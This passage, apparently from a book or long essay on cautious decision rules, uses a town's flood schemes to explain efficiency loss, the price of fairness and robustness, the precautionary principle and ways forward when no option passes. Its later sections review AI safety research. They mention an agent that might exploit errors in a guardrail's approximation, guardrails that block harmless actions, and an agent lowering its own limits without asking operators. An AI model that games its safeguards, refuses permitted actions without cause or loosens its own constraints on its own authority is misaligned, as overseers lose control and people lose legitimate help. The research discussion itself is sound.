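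Bengio and colleagues also list practical problems. Computing the posteriors exactly is usually impossible, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in an approximation. They also have not found a limit on how overcautious the guardrail can be. A simple theory can fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are dangerous, and the guardrail can block those actions while the theory remains plausible. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, which would give the guardrail evidence against such theories.

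## Measuring what the caution costs

Unlike the designers of that guardrail, a council choosing among a few schemes can measure how overcautious its rule is. It can work out how much value the rule gives up, how many acceptable schemes the rule refuses, and how often the council does nothing as a result.

The efficiency loss is the share of the best attainable total that the council gives up by following the conservative rule:

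efficiency loss = (best total − total of the chosen option) ÷ best total

With equal weights, the flood schemes give these figures:

| Rule | Choice, three objectives | Loss | Choice with farmland | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Dam (12) | 0% | Dam (12) | 0% |
| Floor of −2, then highest sum | Levees (8) | 33% | Wetlands (5) | 58% |
| SFELLA | Wetlands (6) | 50% | Wetlands (5) | 58% |
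| Maximin | Wetlands (6) | 50% | Do nothing (0) | 100% |

The percentages depend on where the council puts zero. Suppose it set zero at a town with no drains or bridges, and the status quo was worth 88 points on that scale. The dam would then total 100 and the wetlands 94, so with three objectives maximin would lose 6% of the best total instead of 50%. The council gives up 6 points either way, so it should report the points as well as the percentage.

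The council needs a separate judgement of which options are acceptable before it can work out what share of them a rule refuses. Suppose residents would be content with the levees or the wetlands but not with the dam. With three objectives, the floor of −2 refuses neither acceptable option, and the status-quo rule refuses one. With farmland added as a fourth objective, the floor refuses one and the status-quo rule refuses both. A rule that accepted everything would score perfectly on this measure, so the council should also count the unacceptable options that each rule accepts. Both rules refuse the dam, so that count is zero here.

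A rule can do well on this measure and still have a large efficiency loss. With three objectives, the floor of −2 has an efficiency loss of 33% but no wrong refusals, because the whole loss comes from refusing a dam that residents didn't want.

The council can measure how often it ends up doing nothing only over a series of decisions. Sometimes doing nothing is right because every scheme is bad, so the council should count only the decisions in which somebody had offered it an acceptable scheme.

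Averaging efficiency losses over many decisions can mislead. If a rule gives up all of a 1-point gain from a new bench and none of a 99-point gain from a new sewer, the average loss is 50%, although the town has lost only 1% of the available value. Dividing the total points lost by the total points available avoids this.

### The price of fairness

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) work out how large the efficiency loss defined above can get when each objective is the utility of a person or firm sharing a resource. They call this loss the price of fairness. One of their examples is air traffic in the United States, where delays cost airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had proposed schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost, but the authorities had adopted few of them, apparently because they would have left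 some airlines worse off.

Bertsimas and colleagues study two fairness rules. Max-min fairness is leximin, applied after dividing each party's utility by the most that party could get. Proportional fairness is the sum-of-logarithms rule with every reference score at zero. It justifies a transfer from one party to another if the gainer's utility rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls.

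Their main theorem has three assumptions:

- No party's utility is negative.
- The set of attainable results is convex, so it includes all mixtures of its members, and compact, which means bounded and including its own edges. This often holds when the parties can divide the resource finely and extra amounts bring no more benefit than earlier ones. It also holds if the parties accept lotteries and count expected utilities.
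- Every party has the same highest attainable utility, which must be above zero and can be set to 1.

With n parties, the efficiency loss is then at most

1 − 4n ÷ (n + 1)² under max-min fairness, and

1 − (2√n − 1) ÷ n under proportional fairness.

The max-min bound is tight, meaning that some problem reaches it, for every n. Bertsimas and colleagues showed the proportional bound to be tight only when √n is a whole number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* later supplied the exact limit for every n, but the improvement is small:

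| Parties | Max-min fairness | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% |

With 100 parties, max-min fairness guarantees only about 4% of the best possible total, and proportional fairness guarantees 19%. These are worst-case figures, and the loss in a particular problem may be far smaller.

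**Why the max-min bound holds.** Let φ be the highest utility that all n parties can have at the same time. The fair choice gives each party at least φ, so its total is at least nφ. The remaining step is to find how much larger the best total could be.

Because the attainable set is convex, a flat boundary passes through the point where everyone has φ and keeps every attainable result on one side. The boundary works like a list of prices. There are numbers γ_1 to γ_n, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that every attainable result satisfies

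γ_1·u_1 + … + γ_n·u_n ≤ φ

Each party can reach a utility of 1 on its own, so no weight is above φ. Under these weights, total utility is largest when the parties with the lowest weights are served first, up to a utility of 1 each, until the weighted sum reaches φ. The weighted sum of the unserved utility is then 1 − φ. Since no weight is above φ, at least (1 − φ)/φ units of utility remain unserved, and the total is at most n + 1 − 1/φ.

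The fair choice therefore keeps at least nφ ÷ (n + 1 − 1/φ) of the best total. This fraction is smallest when φ is 2 ÷ (n + 1), where it equals 4n ÷ (n + 1)².

Suppose two districts share a pump. Fully protecting the first takes half the pump's capacity, and fully protecting the second takes all of it. Max-min fairness gives each district two-thirds of full protection, for a total of 1.33. The most efficient plan protects the first district fully and the second by half, for a total of 1.5. Max-min fairness therefore loses 11.1% of the efficient total, which equals the bound for two parties.

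Bertsimas and colleagues use a communications line made of several links, each with a capacity of 1, to show that larger problems can also reach the bound. In the three-link case, three short connections each use a different link, and two long connections use all three links. The most efficient plan gives each short connection a rate of 1 and the long ones nothing, for a total of 3. Max-min fairness gives all five connections a rate of one-third, for a total of 1.67, a loss of 44%. The loss is this large because each unit given to a long connection takes a unit from each of the three short ones.

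Rescaling everyone's highest utility to 1 makes sense if utilities only describe preferences, but not if they measure years of life or minutes of delay. When parties' maximum utilities differ, the 2011 paper multiplies the share that max-min fairness guarantees, 4n ÷ (n + 1)², by the average maximum divided by the largest. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* replaces this bound with an exact limit.

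For example, suppose full protection is worth 1 point to one district and 0.2 points to another. The 2011 formula puts the loss at no more than 47%, but the largest possible loss is 40%. That loss occurs when a pump can protect either district fully or divide its capacity between them. Using the pump only for the first district gives a total of 1 point, while max-min fairness gives each district half of its own maximum, for a total of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 points.

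As the second district's maximum shrinks towards zero, the loss approaches 50%, because the first district still gives up half of its protection. With n parties, when one can gain far more than all the others, the exact limit on the loss approaches 1 − 1/n under both fair rules, or 90% for ten parties.

Real systems may do better than these limits suggest. According to the same paper, Dickerson and colleagues (2014) found that the price of fairness was small in the standard model of kidney exchange. The paper also reports that Hasankhani and Khademi (2022) found a lower price of fairness for proportional fairness than for max-min fairness in the US heart transplant system, which matches the order the theory predicts for the worst case.

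### Why the bound does not cover the flood schemes

The max-min bound limits the loss to 25% for three parties, but the town loses 50% under maximin with three objectives. The theorem does not apply here because the council can build the dam, the levees or the wetlands but not a mixture, so the attainable set is four separate points.

Bertsimas and colleagues show how much this matters with an example of two parties. The decision-maker can give everything to one party, who gets a utility of 1 while the other gets 0, or split the resource, which gives each party a tiny utility ε. Max-min fairness requires the split, so the loss is 1 − 2ε, or 98% when ε is 0.01. If the parties accepted a fair coin toss for the whole resource, each would have an expected utility of 0.5 and the loss would disappear. But only one party would get anything, as with the two contractors' schemes.

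Allowing lotteries would help the town very little. The lottery with the highest minimum expected score gives the dam a one-in-nine chance and the wetlands an eight-in-nine chance. Its expected scores are +2 on budget, about +2.7 on safety and +2 on ecology, and its loss is still 44%. The flood scores also violate the theorem's other assumptions, since some are negative and the highest attainable scores are 10, 8 and 3. A council with a few fixed schemes has to calculate its own loss, because no general bound will give it that figure.

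### The price of robustness

Caution about uncertain quantities also makes a plan less useful. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2001) study plans that must stay within fixed limits, such as a spending limit, when some of the figures may be wrong. Soyster's method from the 1970s keeps a plan within its limits even if every uncertain figure takes its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim consider this too conservative because so many figures seldom go wrong together.

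Each limit has a budget of uncertainty, Γ, and the plan must stay within the limit if any Γ of its uncertain figures take their worst values. If Γ is 33.9, the plan must allow for 33 figures at their worst values and another nine-tenths of the way there. Setting Γ to zero ignores the uncertainty, and setting it to the number of uncertain figures gives Soyster's method. By raising Γ step by step, a planner can see how much value the plan loses with each increase in protection.

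One of the problems to which they apply the method is the knapsack problem, in which someone picks the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. An invented version for the town has a spending limit of $20 million and a long list of equally valuable culverts to repair. Each repair should cost $100,000 but might cost up to $10,000 more or less. In thousands of dollars, the council can afford x repairs if 100x + 10Γ is at most 20,000, as long as Γ is no larger than x. The table uses Bertsimas and Sim's approximate formula for the chance of breaking a limit, except in the first and last rows, where the answer follows directly from the set-up:

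| Γ | Repairs | Value given up | Chance of overspending, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 199 | 0.5% | 26% |
| 20 | 198 | 1% | 9% |
| 33.9 | 196 | 2% | 1% |
| 60 | 194 | 3% | Less than 0.01% |
| 200 | 181 | 9.5% | 0% |

Giving up the first four repairs reduces the council's chance of overspending from about 50% to 1%. The chance is already almost zero before the council gives up the last thirteen, which eliminate only the tiny risk that remains.

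Protection is cheap here because savings on some repairs offset overruns on others. The more figures there are, the better this works. To keep the chance of breaking a limit below 1%, Bertsimas and Sim calculate that Γ has to be 5 with 5 uncertain figures, 24.3 with 100, 33.9 with 200 and 105 with 2,000. The share of the figures that the planner must guard against therefore falls from 100% to about 5%. (*On the Robust Knapsack Problem* takes the analysis further, and its abstract reports the exact worst-case loss in a knapsack problem when a limited number of weights can be wrong.)

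The worst-case price of fairness, by contrast, rises with the number of parties. The two differ because the repairs all draw on one budget, so their errors can cancel, whereas under a floor or maximin rule a gain on one objective cannot make up for a loss on another. A council can use Γ to be less cautious about the many figures in its budget score, but Γ does not let a good budget score make up for a bad river score.

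The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely to be savings or overruns. If the price of concrete rises, every repair may overrun together, and a Γ of 34 gives much less protection than the table suggests. The method is also little help with a single scheme that has four uncertain scores, because with so few scores the council has to guard against all of them going wrong.

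### The cost depends on the weights

So far, every loss for the flood schemes has used equal weights. But one reason for being cautious was that the council might have the weights wrong. If a point of river ecology really deserves three times the weight of a point of money or safety, the totals for the first three objectives change. Regret here compares each total with the best one under the same weights:

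| Option | Total, equal weights | Total, triple ecology | Regret, equal weights | Regret, triple ecology | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Levees | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Wetlands | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With triple weight on ecology, the dam, which is the incautious choice, has an efficiency loss of 100%, and the wetlands have none. A council that considers both weightings possible could apply minimax regret to them, as it might to states of the world. It would then choose either the levees or the wetlands, since each falls at most 6 points short of the best option under either weighting. Considering intermediate weights on ecology as well doesn't change this, because an option's regret there is never higher than the larger of its regrets under the two original weightings.

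The tie between the levees and the wetlands depends on how the weights are scaled. Tripling one weight raises the sum of the weights from 3 to 5, so a mistake under that weighting counts for more. If the council scales the weights back to a sum of 3, the totals under triple ecology become 0 for the dam, 3.6 for the levees and 7.2 for the wetlands. The largest regrets are then 7.2 for the dam, 4 for the levees and 6 for the wetlands, so the levees win. Neither scaling is obviously correct, and the council should be suspicious of a result that holds under only one of them.

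If the council can say how likely the triple weight is, it can compare average regrets instead. The dam has the lowest average regret if that chance is below one in three, and the wetlands do if it is above. The levees never have the lowest average, for the same reason that no positive weights put them first in a weighted sum.

Changing the weights can justify the wetlands but can't easily justify doing nothing. With farmland included, tripling the weight on ecology gives the wetlands a total of 11, and maximin still selects doing nothing. For doing nothing to have the highest total, ecology would have to count at least three times as much as money and safety, or the dam would beat it. Farmland would then have to count at least twelve times as much as money and safety, or the wetlands would beat it. Few residents would agree to that, even those who care a great deal about the fields. Working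 out the weights that would make a refusal correct is often more informative than a percentage, because people can say whether they agree with those weights.

### Drawing the trade-off

Once the council has chosen its weights, it can plot the losses that a rule avoids against the value that it gives up. It starts with the option it would choose with no protection, tightens the rule in steps, and records two numbers for each new choice: how much smaller the worst loss has become and how much lower the total is. For the flood schemes with equal weights and a common floor, the points are:

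| Objectives | Floor | Choice | Loss avoided | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | −6 | Dam | 0 | 0 |
| Three | −2 | Levees | 5 | 4 |
| Three | 0 | Wetlands | 6 | 6 |
| With farmland | −6 | Dam | 0 | 0 |
| With farmland | −2 | Wetlands | 5 | 7 |
| With farmland | 0 | Do nothing | 6 | 12 |

If the council plots value given up against loss avoided, the slope between two points shows how much value it gives up for each extra point of protection. With three objectives, choosing the levees avoids the first 5 points of loss and gives up 0.8 points of value for each. Moving to the wetlands avoids a sixth point of loss and gives up 2 more points of value. With farmland included, avoiding each of the first 5 points means giving up 1.4 points of value, and avoiding the sixth means giving up 5. The floor of −2 looks reasonable in both cases. A council that wants a floor of zero would have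 to explain why avoiding a one-point loss of farmland is worth giving up the wetlands' entire 5-point total.

The council should leave out any option that another one beats on one count and at least matches on the other. For example, with farmland included, the levees avoid 3 points of loss and give up 7 points of value, while the wetlands avoid 5 and also give up 7. The council should also draw the curve as steps, because a straight line between the dam and the levees would suggest there are schemes in between.

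Four schemes give only a few points, so a council that makes many decisions would do better to run each version of the rule on a file of past decisions and add up the results. If it then picks the version that did best, it should test that version on decisions left out of the first calculation, since it may have done best by luck. The file will also understate the losses if the surveyors missed some of the harm.

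Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, derive a worst-case version of the curve. They choose the allocation that maximizes the sum of u_j^(1−β) ÷ (1 − β) over all parties, where β measures aversion to inequality. When β is 0, this is the ordinary sum of the u_j. The allocation approaches proportional fairness as β approaches 1, and max-min fairness as β grows without limit.

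In the worst case with n parties, the share of the highest attainable total that is achieved shrinks roughly as n^(−β/(β+1)), and the share of the highest attainable minimum shrinks roughly as n^(−1/β). If β is 1 and the number of parties grows a hundredfold, the guaranteed share of the total falls to about a tenth of what it was, and the guaranteed share of the minimum to about a hundredth. If β is 4, they fall to about a fortieth and a third. Raising β protects the worst-off party better but guarantees less in total.

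They accept that a manager could use historical data to set β, but see an advantage in a worst-case curve that doesn't depend on any particular case. Airlines with competing interests would be unlikely to accept a balance that changed with the details of each schedule. The town's council would have the same problem if it reset its floor for every scheme, because each developer would argue for the setting that suited its own project. Past decisions are still a better guide than the worst-case curve to how much usefulness the town loses by having a floor, so the council could use them to choose the setting, then fix it before the next proposals arrive.

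The curve should also be redrawn with other weights that residents find plausible. With three objectives and triple weight on ecology, moving from the dam to the levees avoids 5 points of loss and gains 6 points of value. Moving from the levees to the wetlands avoids 1 more point of loss and gains another 6 points of value. If the curve rises under some weights and falls under others, residents who disagree about the floor may really be disagreeing about how much the river matters.

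## What to do when no option passes

Once farmland is on the list, nothing the council could build passes the status-quo rule. Doing nothing still passes, so the council can leave things as they are while it looks for something better.

Floors measured from a fixed point don't guarantee even that. Suppose the town's old flood wall is crumbling, and flood safety will fall by 5 points unless the council acts. The schemes have the same effects as before, but the council now measures every score from today's conditions and sets a floor of −2 on each objective:

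| Option | Net budget | Flood safety | River ecology | Farmland | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | +10 | +3 | −6 | 0 | River ecology |
| Levees | +5 | −1 | −1 | −3 | Farmland |
| Wetlands | +1 | −3 | +3 | −1 | Flood safety |
| Do nothing | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | Flood safety |

Every option breaks the council's own rule, including doing nothing. Waiting for a better scheme breaks it too, because the council does nothing while it waits.

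### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, a guideline for dealing with uncertain harm to health or the environment, runs into the same difficulty. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, finds versions of it in at least fourteen international documents. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, strong versions like this one, unlike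 weak ones, reverse the burden of proof and cover threats that are neither serious nor irreversible.

Sunstein argues that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action. It rules out any step that creates a risk to health or the environment, but in the cases where people invoke it, every option creates such a risk, from strict regulation to doing nothing. For example, levees might burst and drown people who moved in behind them, while doing nothing leaves the existing houses to flood. The principle amounts to requiring that every option, including doing nothing, stay above a floor even in the worst case.

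Sunstein argues that many people find the principle helpful because they overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss from the status quo more than a missed benefit, and they assume that nature is benign. They also concentrate on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how probable a danger is, and forget that regulation has side effects. The status-quo rule builds the greater concern for losses from the status quo into the scores. If a house floods because the council did nothing, the rule counts no loss, so it avoids Sunstein's contradiction only by leaving out a harm that he wants counted.

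In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, Sunstein (2005) grants that regulators shouldn't wait for certainty, and that paying to prevent a small chance of disaster can be sensible insurance. He still favours balancing costs against benefits rather than following the precautionary principle. For the town, this means going back to a weighted sum and having to choose weights, which it adopted floors to avoid.

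Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, tries instead to repair the principle by keeping a demanding rule but limiting where it applies. Decision-makers should follow maximin only when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threats under consideration are realistic. This version can't forbid everything, because maximin always ranks some option first. However, it gives no guidance when every option might end in an unacceptable disaster, and the crumbling wall could easily be such a case. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein replied that the argument risks being trivial, since people who can avoid a possible catastrophe by giving up almost nothing should obviously do so. This is a little unfair, because the council must establish that Gardiner's conditions hold before it may ignore the possible gains, and in practice people often argue about whether they do.

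In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel (2015) requires a precaution to be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle that calls for a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the consistent precautions. Suppose the town's version calls for a precaution against any course that could plausibly lose 5 points or more on some objective. Doing nothing would lose 5 points on safety, so the council has to act. The dam would lose 6 points on ecology, so the same version forbids it. The levees and the wetlands would each lose at most 3 points on any objective, and efficiency favours the levees because they score better on budget.

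If the trigger were 3 points instead of 5, the version would forbid all four options, and if it were 6, the version would not require the council to act. Steel holds that uncertainty should not become a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat, which counts against any version too strict to recommend an option. This gives the council a good reason to move the trigger from 3 to 5. But a council that moves the trigger whenever no option passes is in effect lowering its floors.

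Economists have defined versions that always produce an answer. In one, the expert-panel rule that Bastianello and colleagues study, the most pessimistic valuation decides when the experts disagree. Earlier work that they build on derives this rule from two axioms. The first is that the final choice respects any unanimous ranking. The second, called default to certainty, is that a sure result beats an uncertain policy unless every expert thinks the policy is at least as good. Doing nothing gets special treatment only if its result is certain. Sunstein later moved some way towards this view. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he accepts maximin for some choices where the probabilities are unknown and the worst case is catastrophic.

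His charge therefore succeeds against the Wingspread version, read literally, and against any set of floors that nobody may lower. It fails against versions that rank the options, and against Steel's as long as some trigger separates the precaution from the harm. It also fails against the Rio version, but only because that version rules out just one excuse for delay, which wouldn't help the council choose between levees and wetlands.

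### Finding the block and designing around it

When no option passes, a council should start with the remedies that give up the least protection. Under the status-quo rule again, with farmland on the list and a sound flood wall, the wetlands need the smallest change to pass, one point of farmland.

The council should then check whether the farmland score is right. Perhaps nobody has farmed those fields for years, or the surveyors counted them twice. Correcting a mistaken score doesn't weaken any protection. Dropping farmland from the list of objectives would also unblock the wetlands, but it would end all protection for the fields and lead developers to expect the council to drop any objective that gets in the way.

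If the score is right, the council can look for new options, including combinations of old ones. Before farmland was counted, levees and wetlands together would have scored (+6, +6, +2), if the scores add. That passes the status-quo rule and totals 14, more than the dam. With farmland included, the combination fails because both schemes take fields, and their combined farmland loss is 4 points.

The council can deal with that by compensating the farmers. Suppose it can create replacement farmland at a cost of 1 point of budget for each point of farmland:

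| Option | Net budget | Flood safety | River ecology | Farmland | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetlands | +1 | +2 | +3 | −1 | 5 |
| Wetlands with replacement farmland | 0 | +2 | +3 | 0 | 5 |
| Levees and wetlands | +6 | +6 | +2 | −4 | 10 |
| Levees and wetlands with replacement farmland | +2 | +6 | +2 | 0 | 10 |

The second and fourth options pass. If the dam would use up the town's borrowing limit, so that nothing else could be built alongside it, the best attainable total is still 12. The efficiency loss then falls from 100% to 17%, and no objective ends up below the status quo. Much of the efficiency loss blamed on a conservative rule may come from having too few options to choose from.

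Packages have their own weaknesses. Adding the scores may overstate the protection, since levees and wetlands might protect some of the same houses. The package also passes on ecology only because the wetlands' gain covers the levees' loss, so anglers whose stretch of river gets the levees would still be worse off. And a council that builds the levees first may run out of money or interest before it builds the wetlands. It can guard against this by building the wetlands and the replacement fields first.

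Compensation can defeat the rule's purpose if the council accepts it too freely. The dam's developer could offer to restore a river in another valley, gaining 6 points of ecology for 6 points of budget. The dam would then score (+4, +8, 0, 0) and pass, even though the town's own river would be as damaged as it would be without the offer. So the council has to decide which losses are replaceable. A farmer may accept another field in place of a lost one, but a fish species that lives only in this river can't be replaced if it dies out.

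The losers must also actually receive the compensation. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. A council that used this test would be adding up gains and losses in money, which would not protect the farmers.

Finally, the losers may hold out for more. The wetlands option has only 1 point of budget to spare, so if replacement farmland costs 1.1 points, the scheme fails even though the town as a whole would gain. The larger package leaves up to 1.5 points for each point of farmland, so the council has more room to negotiate, but the farmers also have more reason to bargain.

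### Gathering information and ignoring small risks

When a score is uncertain, the council can pay for a better estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a proper survey would find no harm to farmland. The wetlands would then pass with a total of 6, so the survey is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points on average to a council that would otherwise do nothing. The status-quo rule still forbids a survey that costs 0.2 points, because it scores −0.2 on budget and zero on the other objectives until the results arrive. The council can avoid this problem by keeping a research fund that counts as part of the status quo.

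Research doesn't reduce protection in itself, but the delay does when conditions are getting worse. If the town loses a point of safety each year as the wall crumbles, it loses 2 points during a two-year study. A council can also keep commissioning surveys until it gets the answer it wants. If each survey has an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing a scheme, the chance that at least one of seven does so is 52%. The council should set the number of surveys in advance and judge the results together.

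New information can also disrupt a cautious plan for no good reason. Bastianello and colleagues use an example in which the sensitivity of global temperatures to carbon dioxide is low, medium or high. The experts agree that the chance of low sensitivity is one in three, but know nothing about how the rest divides between medium and high. One coastal plan works if sensitivity is low or high, and another works if it is medium or high. The first has at least a one-in-three chance of success and the second has a two-in-three chance, so a cautious government picks the second.

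Suppose the government learns that sensitivity is not high. The first plan's chance of working is still at least one in three, but the second plan's could be as low as zero, because medium sensitivity might have been impossible all along. The government therefore switches to the first plan. If it had learned that sensitivity was high, either plan would have worked. It therefore starts with the second plan even though neither report would make it prefer that plan. It can avoid this reversal by deciding in advance what to do after each report and sticking to that decision.

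Research cannot rule out every remote risk, so the council could agree to ignore those below a stated probability. American regulators, for example, have often treated a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer as negligible. The threshold weakens Sunstein's objection, because many of the risks that lead the rule to forbid every option are far-fetched. The council has to apply it to the risks of doing nothing as well, or the threshold will only bias the rule towards building.

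This remedy gives up all protection against risks below the threshold, however severe. It is also easy to abuse. If a levee has a 2% chance of failing, an engineer can divide that into five causes with a 0.4% chance each, all below a threshold of 1%. The council should therefore compare the threshold with the total chance of a bad result on each objective. Even then, small chances add up over many decisions. And a threshold doesn't help the wetlands option pass, because its harm to farmland is certain.

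### Asking someone who knows more

Suppose a new operator works the town's sluice gates and can phone an experienced engineer. If the operator calls every day, the town is as safe as the engineer can make it, but the engineer might as well do the job. Several papers on learning agents show how much the operator can reduce the calls before the town is in danger.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a number β, such as 95%. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

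To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor choose the action if this result beats the agent's own cautious plan by more than a random margin, or if the cautious plan is worth nothing. The second condition prevents paralysis when every action leads to ruin under some plausible model.

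Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of asking falls towards zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

the agent never causes a given event for the first time. Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c depends on the event.

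Suppose nobody has ever opened the gates at high tide. The proof uses an imaginary trap model, identical to the true model except that all reward stops forever once someone does. Until then, the data fit both models equally well, so the ratio of the trap model's probability to the true model's stays at a constant, c. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the trap model. Opening the gates at high tide is then worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent either does something else or asks.

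Nobody has to tell the agent that the event is bad, or even describe it. But β may have to be extremely high. If w is 1% and c is 0.1, keeping the chance of failure to 5% requires a β of 99.995%. β can be lower if the mentor is in control for a while first, because the agent gathers evidence for the true model. If that raises w to 50%, a β of 99.75% is enough.

The result applies to good events too. If opening the gates at high tide would save the town, the engineer has to do it first. After that, the theorem no longer prevents the agent from opening them at the wrong moment. The proofs also assume that the true model and the mentor's actual policy are on the agent's lists, and that real rewards never fall to zero. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that computing the agent's probabilities is generally intractable, and they give no limit on how many questions the agent asks before the chance of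 asking becomes small.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, limit how often an agent asks a mentor for help. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances over T rounds is the chance of surviving them all. They want the agent to survive nearly as often as the mentor does, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls towards zero as T grows.

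Their first theorem is that this is impossible in general. Suppose the river level can fall into 10,000 narrow bands, each with its own safe gate setting, and knowing the right setting for one band doesn't help in guessing the others. Over a million rounds the operator asks 1,000 questions, so at least 9,000 bands remain unexplored, and in those the operator guesses wrong about half the time. Even if a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, about 450,000 wrong guesses leave roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival, whereas the engineer would have survived for certain.

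Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not fatal. (For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated on a few values.) The second, local generalisation, is that advice given in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, if the engineer's setting for a river level of 3 metres is used at 3.1 metres, the added risk is at most a constant L times the 0.1-metre difference.

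The agent then mostly follows an ordinary learning method, which means it makes few mistakes. Before taking an action, it asks the mentor for help if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. This limits the harm from each mistake. The agent also asks at random now and then to keep learning. Its extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero as T grows.

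How often it has to ask depends heavily on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improve the bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of a million rounds spent asking comes to:

| Measurements | 2024 bound, T^(−1/(4n+2)) | 2025 bound, T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
|---|---|---|
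| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

Halving the 2025 figure takes 16 times as many rounds with one measurement and about 4 million times as many with ten. The safety guarantee also weakens as the number of measurements grows. With the constants set to 1, the 2024 limit on extra risk over a million rounds is about 0.14 for one measurement and about 7 for ten, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. These are worst-case bounds, and a real operator might need far fewer calls. Still, they offer little reassurance for an agent that must account for many features of its surroundings.

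The 2025 paper also shows that, under similar assumptions, an agent can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor on average when some actions are irreversible. Some earlier guarantees compared an agent only with the best it could still do from its current position, so an agent could do irreversible harm and still count as a success. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place, so that harm counts against the agent. The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, and the 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to use such an agent if no available mentor is almost always safe.

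Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has nobody to ask and can only act or abstain. Abstaining always scores zero, while acting scores at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that similar situations have similar rewards and that acting is known to be worthwhile in one situation. The agent acts only within a trusted region around that situation, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows harm. If the situations it meets are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its average shortfall from the best possible choices goes to zero over time.

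Caution doesn't help if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 rounds, and acting either gains 1 point every time or loses 999 every time. Trying once loses 999 points if acting is harmful, and never trying forgoes 1,000 if acting is beneficial. Liaw and Plaut conclude that such an agent should always abstain. But the two losses here are almost equal, so the argument for abstaining works only if acting could lose more or there is a separate reason to fear that loss more. Abstaining must also be safe, and it is not safe when the flood wall is crumbling.

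*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) shows a related result: even when no mistake is fatal, a learner that may abstain can't always avoid both mistakes and penalised abstentions. The learner predicts labels one at a time over T rounds. For any α between 0 and 1, there is a sequence on which it makes at least on the order of T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) penalised abstentions. With a million rounds and α at one third, that means about 100 mistakes or 10,000 penalised abstentions, ignoring constants.

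### Lowering a floor, and who may do it

If the wall is crumbling, combining levees, wetlands and replacement farmland would score (+2, +1, +2, 0) against today's conditions and pass every floor. But if there is no spare land, the council has only the original four options and has to lower a floor. Which scheme passes depends on which floor it lowers. Lowering the farmland floor from −2 to −3 lets the levees pass, while lowering the safety floor to −3 lets the wetlands pass. If the council lowers all the floors together, both schemes pass at −3 and tie on the equal-weight sum.

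A council that chooses which floor to lower after seeing this table is in effect choosing the scheme. It should set the order for lowering floors before it sees any proposals, starting with the objectives whose losses are easiest to repair, and lower each floor only as far as necessary. Each floor also needs a second, lower limit that stays fixed even in an emergency. Without one, a council that started with ecology would keep lowering that floor until it reached −6 and the dam passed. Soft maximin and the extra goal term in the shutdown proposal also allow small losses, at a rate set in advance, but they do so in every decision, while a council can limit its exceptions to cases where no option passes.

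Neither the developer nor the surveyors who score the schemes should decide whether to lower a floor. The people who would bear the loss have the best claim to be heard, but if they can refuse outright, the council may again have no scheme it can approve. A separate body could reasonably decide by a large majority after hearing them, with legal floors left to the legislature. But a way around a veto can also serve bad ends, as the first partition of Poland showed. A software agent should have to ask its operators before lowering a floor, because a floor it can lower by itself doesn't restrain it.

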